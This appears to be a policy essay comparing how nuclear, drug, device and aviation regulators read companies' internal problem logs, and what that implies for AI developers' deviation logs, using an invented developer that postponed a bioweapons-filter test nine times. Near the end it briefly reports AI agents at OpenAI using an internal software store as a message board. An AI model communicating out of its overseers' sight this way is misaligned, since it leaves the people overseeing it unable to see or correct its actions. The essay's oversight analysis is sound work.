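| In-depth follow-up | 4 to 8 problems a year, 61 to 81 hours | 7 to 9 problems a year, 90 to 110 hours |
| Visit by an inspection team | Every two years, 212 to 288 hours | Every three years, 64 to 81 hours |

Based on the midpoints, a one-reactor site now gets about 30 percent fewer hours of these reviews a year. The whole cut comes from the team visit, while inspectors follow up more individual problems. During other routine inspections, they also spend 10 to 15 percent of their time checking how the plant handled problems in the area they are inspecting.

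Inspectors choose samples partly by risk. They can draw on the plant's own audits, past violations, complaints to its employee concerns program and databases at corporate headquarters. To find trends, they check backlog lists, repeated work orders and decisions to keep using a part that doesn't meet its specification. For some problems, the visiting team looks back at least five years.

This approach would work well in the invented quarter. The inspectors' list of weaknesses includes staff repeatedly deferring corrective work without evaluating the deferrals, which is very close to what happened with the filter test. The daily screening might miss any one of the nine extensions, but an inspector who searched six months of entries for repeated delays would probably find them all.

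Inspectors also look for signs that staff have stopped recording problems. They compare the faults they find with those the plant has recorded, and treat a lack of entries from one part of the organization as a possible sign that people there report too little. They interview workers, mostly below supervisor level. Suggested questions include whether people deal with problems informally and whether a supervisor has to approve an entry. If an AI developer's log dropped from 48 entries to 30 when a regulator gained access, the regulator could use the same checks.

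Plants also have a reason to record small violations. Under the NRC's enforcement policy, a low-level violation that a plant puts into its corrective action program usually brings no fine. A plant that leaves it out risks losing this treatment.

### A warning at Davis-Besse

On March 7, 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel head of its reactor vessel. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), by Congress's audit office, GAO, calls this the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Boric acid from the cooling system had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the head's carbon steel, normally 165 millimeters thick, leaving only 6.35 millimeters of stainless steel lining, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An NRC inspection report (2002) faulted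 the plant for poorly implementing its corrosion program.

The plant's records contained a warning almost two years earlier. Condition Report 2000-0782, which NRC inspectors reviewed during a refueling shutdown in April 2000, described boric acid corrosion. The agency's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, later investigated what the agency had done with this and other warnings, and NRC (2003) released the inquiry that October. Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, lists its five findings:

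- Headquarters had not built the issues raised in two industry-wide letters about corrosion and cracking into its inspection program.
- Managers in the regional office communicated poorly with one another about the leaks at Davis-Besse.
- Those managers had seen reports of recurring leaks, but didn't order inspections during the shutdown to check whether the plant had completed its plan to resolve them.
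- Two resident inspectors, and possibly a third inspector, read the condition report without recognizing its significance.
- The inspectors didn't pass the information to regional managers, so headquarters didn't consider it in November 2001 when deciding to let the plant run past the end of the year.

The inspectors therefore had the raw record rather than a manager's summary, but they seem to have lacked the knowledge to interpret it. Inspector General Bell (2004) argued in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that if the inspectors had known more about headquarters' work on leaks and corrosion across the industry, they would have seen why the report mattered and alerted their managers.

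The NRC responded by training inspectors on boric acid and on keeping a questioning attitude. It also changed Inspection Procedure 71152 to require three to six in-depth follow-ups a year and a search for trends every six months. Bell objected that the agency had mostly addressed its handling of corrosion and had not fixed the communication failures among headquarters, the regional offices and inspectors. The trend search does give inspectors a regular way to report a pattern upward, but it would help with an unfamiliar kind of fault only if someone recognized the pattern as dangerous.

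The agency's leaders had rejected much of an earlier Inspector General report on the decision to let the plant delay its shutdown. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, wrote for the whole Commission that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The findings about the condition report met much less resistance. Collins, a senior NRC official, agreed that the agency needed to improve its regulatory programs and called its handling of Davis-Besse an institutional failure.

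Davis-Besse is a single case that people studied because it went wrong, so it can't show how often reading plants' records prevents trouble. The NRC needed access to the condition report to act on it, but access was clearly not enough. An official reading an AI developer's log could make the same mistake with entry 29, which moves the filter test to August 31 because a launch takes priority. Unless the official told the people deciding whether to question the launch, they would know no more than if the regulator had never seen the entry.

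### What the FDA chooses not to read

The FDA has worried more about how expecting a regulator to read a record changes what its author writes. Many of the companies it regulates have a quality assurance unit, separate from manufacturing, that audits whether staff followed procedures. Compliance Policy Guide 130.300 (FDA, 2007) says that FDA inspectors will not review or copy the results of these audits during routine inspections. The policy, which the agency announced in 1978 alongside rules for laboratory studies, aims to encourage audits that are "candid and meaningful".

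The FDA can instead ask a company to certify in writing that it carried out the audits and made any required corrections. It will still read the audits in four situations:

- a directed or for-cause inspection of a company that sponsors or monitors a clinical trial
- litigation, including a grand jury subpoena or other law enforcement action
- an inspection under a warrant, where a statute authorizes access to the records
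- a search under a judicial warrant.

The FDA also keeps access to the records its regulations require on investigations of product failures and manufacturing errors. This limits the policy's support for AI developers that want to keep their logs from regulators. A deviation log is closer to a failure record, which describes what went wrong with a particular product, than to an audit, which is one employee's judgment of how well colleagues and their procedures are working. Under a similar policy, regulators could inspect the record of the nine postponements, but not an internal auditor's view that the head of safeguards grants extensions too easily.

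FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* makes a similar distinction for drug makers. A company may throw away the report of a routine audit once it has verified all the corrections, but it must keep the documentation of those corrections. If an audit finds a problem with a mixing step and the company changes the mixing time, an inspector can read the revised production record even if the audit report no longer exists. The inspector might not learn how bluntly the auditor described the problem, or how many times the auditor raised it before the company changed the procedure.

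This protection relies on the FDA's restraint, since the guide binds neither the agency nor the companies. It also has a drawback, because the FDA can learn from a certificate that an audit took place, but not whether the auditor asked sensible questions. An AI developer could truthfully certify that it had reviewed its exceptions and made all the corrections the review called for, even if the reviewer had considered each of the nine extensions harmless.

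### The end of the device exemption

For medical device makers, the regulation itself used to exempt management reviews, quality audits and reports of supplier audits. The FDA replaced that regulation to align more closely with an international standard (*Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*, 2024). The new version, which took effect on February 2, 2026, does not include the exemption.

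Most commenters who raised the exemption with the FDA wanted to keep it, according to a passage from the rule that LeBlanc (2024) quotes in *FDA inspections*, a post on a forum for regulatory professionals. Others asked the agency to clarify whether inspectors could see the records. The FDA says in its *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions* that manufacturers already have to give such documents to other regulators, so making them available to its own inspectors adds no burden.

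That answers a complaint about paperwork well, but it only partly addresses candor, the FDA's own reason for not reading audits. If an auditor's report already goes to a foreign regulator, the auditor may have little more to fear from the FDA reading it too. But this doesn't apply to a company that sells only in the United States, or to an auditor who worries mainly about American enforcement.

The change may be smaller in practice than in law. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports an FDA official saying that inspectors need a reason to open these files, such as violations in how a company manages risk. A lawyer on the same panel still called the change "huge". *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that the FDA's website still listed the old policy guide as current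 the day after the rule took effect. That guide covers every kind of company the FDA regulates, including device makers. It now carries a notice that it predates the rule and refers manufacturers to the new requirements.

The FDA's February 2026 change allows a useful study of whether auditors write more cautiously when the regulator can read their reports. If they do, device makers' audit reports should become blander after the change than drug makers' reports, which the old policy still covers. A researcher would need companies to share audits from before and after the change, and the companies with the most revealing audits would have the most reason to refuse.

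### What airlines share with the FAA

Airlines have a different arrangement with the FAA, which gets sensitive information but gives up most of its power to punish people with it. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other employees voluntarily report safety problems, including their own mistakes. At a typical airline, a committee with one member each from the company, the employees' union and the FAA reviews the reports and tries to agree on what to do. The FAA member can therefore discuss individual cases, often without learning the employee's name.

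If the committee accepts a report, the FAA generally won't fine the employee or suspend their license over the mistake. The program excludes reports that appear to involve a crime, substance abuse, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. An employee can lose protection by not completing the corrective action, such as retraining.

The second program, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), uses data that aircraft record on routine flights, such as speed and rate of descent during an approach. The airline removes identifying details, and typically only a designated gatekeeper, often a pilot from the union, can link a flight to its crew. The FAA receives only aggregate data. Its regulations bar it from using data from an approved program to penalize the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

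Congress has also allowed the FAA to withhold voluntarily supplied safety information from the public if disclosure would discourage people from providing it. The FAA can still investigate a mistake reported this way using evidence from other sources, such as a controller's report or a passenger's video.

ASAP corresponds fairly well to staff reports of deviations at an AI developer, and FOQA to monitoring software that detects them. ASAP protects employees who report in exchange for the details they provide. The main worry with FOQA is that managers or officials will use the data to blame individuals, so the airline controls who can identify the crew.

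A FOQA report would reveal little about the invented quarter, though. The rate of unsteady landings is useful because thousands of flights follow the same approach path. One AI company's rate of approved exceptions might count a late document and an untested biological weapons filter equally. The filter exception needs review by something more like an ASAP committee, whose members can ask why the team needed a ninth extension.

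### How much protection changes reporting

The best-known figures on reporting come from Denmark, where a 2001 law let air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment. The number of reports filed reportedly rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Protection very likely contributed to such a large increase, but the law also made reporting compulsory. Without a control group, the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from confidentiality, immunity or the new obligation. Many of the additional reports were probably about minor events.

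Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital nursing teams. She expected better teams to make fewer errors, but found that teams with more approachable managers had higher rates of detected errors, apparently because their members were more willing to discuss them. A separate researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed how the teams worked. Although the study covered only eight teams and didn't change how anyone treated them, it gives a reason not to treat a low count of detected errors as a sign of safety.

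Neither case isolates how staff respond when a regulator starts reading a previously private log, which is the effect that matters most for AI developers. Danish controllers gained several protections at once, and the nurses' reports were read by their own colleagues and managers. The evidence supports the view that fear suppresses reports, but an AI regulator can't use it to estimate whether access would reduce entries by 2 percent or by half. A regulator could measure the effect by reading some teams' logs before others' and comparing how many deviations each team recorded with how many an independent check found.

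### Sixty deviations

An invented example shows how much depends on that number. Suppose a developer has 60 deviations in a quarter, and staff record 80 percent of them (48) if only the company reads the log, but 50 percent (30) if a regulator reads it too. The company's log would then have 18 fewer entries because of the regulator's access.

Let *c* be the share of recorded deviations that the company fixes on its own, and *r* the share that get fixed when the regulator also reads the log. If every deviation matters equally and nobody fixes one that isn't in the log, access leads to more repairs when:

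30*r* > 48*c*, or *r* > 1.6*c*

Suppose the company alone fixes 24 of the 48 deviations it records. If it records only 30 when the regulator has access, the regulator has to get more than 80 percent of those fixed to increase the number of repairs. At 90 percent, 27 get fixed, three more than the company fixes alone. But if the company alone fixes more than 62.5 percent of the 48, it makes more than 30 repairs, so access reduces the total even if the regulator gets all 30 fixed.

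So access is most useful at companies that write problems down and then neglect them. The invented developer looks like one, since it recorded all nine extensions and still didn't run the test. A company that corrects nearly everything in its log has much more to lose if it starts recording fewer problems, but an outsider may find it hard to tell the two kinds apart without reading their logs.

The result also depends on which entries disappear. If staff stop recording trivial delays but still record serious failures, losing the 18 entries may do little harm, and the regulator will have less to read. If they leave out entries that embarrass a manager, the equation could greatly underestimate the harm, because one uncorrected filter may matter more than all the other deviations together.

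Random omissions would not hide a repeated problem well. If staff had an independent 50 percent chance of recording each of the nine extensions, at least two would still appear in the log about 98 percent of the time. But the omissions are unlikely to be independent, because the same manager approved all nine extensions. If that manager started granting extensions in conversation, the log might contain none of them.

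Some people will also fix a problem without recording it. This reduces the immediate loss, but it keeps the company from noticing when several teams have the same fault.

### Where AI developers differ

Nuclear inspectors mostly check plants against rules and technical specifications that a regulator has imposed or approved. AI developers write their own rules, so a developer that expects a regulator to read its noncompliance log could loosen a rule instead of hiding a breach. The regulator would have to read changes to the rules along with the log, or it might mistake a weaker rule for better compliance.

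The NRC had also sent plants letters about boric acid corrosion and cracked reactor components years before the discovery at Davis-Besse, so its inspectors could have been trained to recognize the danger. Nobody has a comparable catalog for AI developers of which small anomalies come before serious failures. At OpenAI, responders saw agents using an internal software store as a message board and didn't realize how much it mattered. A visiting official might have missed its importance too. Readers of these records can't yet rely on counting known types of fault, so narrative detail and follow-up are especially valuable.

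Anonymity is also harder to provide. Dozens of airlines can pool their data without revealing much about any one pilot, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If an official learned that an unnamed developer had delayed a test of its biological weapons filter, the official could probably guess the company, and employees there could guess the team.

An FAA promise not to suspend a license is valuable to pilots, but AI engineers generally have no professional license. They are more likely to worry about being dismissed or giving the state evidence against their company, so protecting them from official fines would do little. A closer equivalent to the FAA's promise would protect employees from retaliation and treat a company leniently if it promptly records and fixes a minor deviation.

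Monitoring software reduces dependence on willing staff, but managers still decide which systems to monitor and how long to keep the data. An automatic record can also fail for the same reason as the safeguard it is supposed to check, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The NRC budgets 754 hours a year for inspecting a one-reactor site. At that rate, 15 AI developers would need only about seven full-time inspectors. Finding people who could recognize an equivalent of Condition Report 2000-0782 would be harder.

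### The case for limiting regulator access

The best argument for limiting access is that employees may not record problems if a regulator can read what they write. The company's own engineers, who can usually fix a problem fastest, would then lose that information too. If frank discussion moves from written records to conversations, a later investigator will find less evidence than if the regulator had stayed away.

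Penalties make this worse. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the FAA's protection or the NRC's leniency, so an engineer who logs a three-day delay helps colleagues but may also help the state sue the company. Opening such logs to the Attorney General before the law treats minor, corrected deviations more leniently would require more candor from staff than the law encourages.

Letting a regulator read every record can also give false comfort. At Davis-Besse, officials had the condition report and still let the plant run. A company could cite a regulator's silence about an entry as a sign that the entry was acceptable. Officials who had read a warning and not acted on it might be slower to criticize the company for ignoring it.

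These arguments are strongest against routine access to employees' frank opinions and internal audits, which the FDA still avoids for drug makers. They are much weaker against access to the dates of a required test, the approvals for postponing it and the result, so they don't justify keeping every deviation private. Staff could record the nine extensions without admitting fault, and a regulator could still see that nobody had tested the filter.

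A rule that lets officials open files only when they have a reason would protect candor better than letting them read the files constantly, but the reason may come late. At the invented developer, no outside sign would reveal the untested filter until someone misused the model, so officials relying on such signs would have no reason to look before then. Requiring the company to report the age of each overdue safeguard test could give them a reason without opening the rest of the log.
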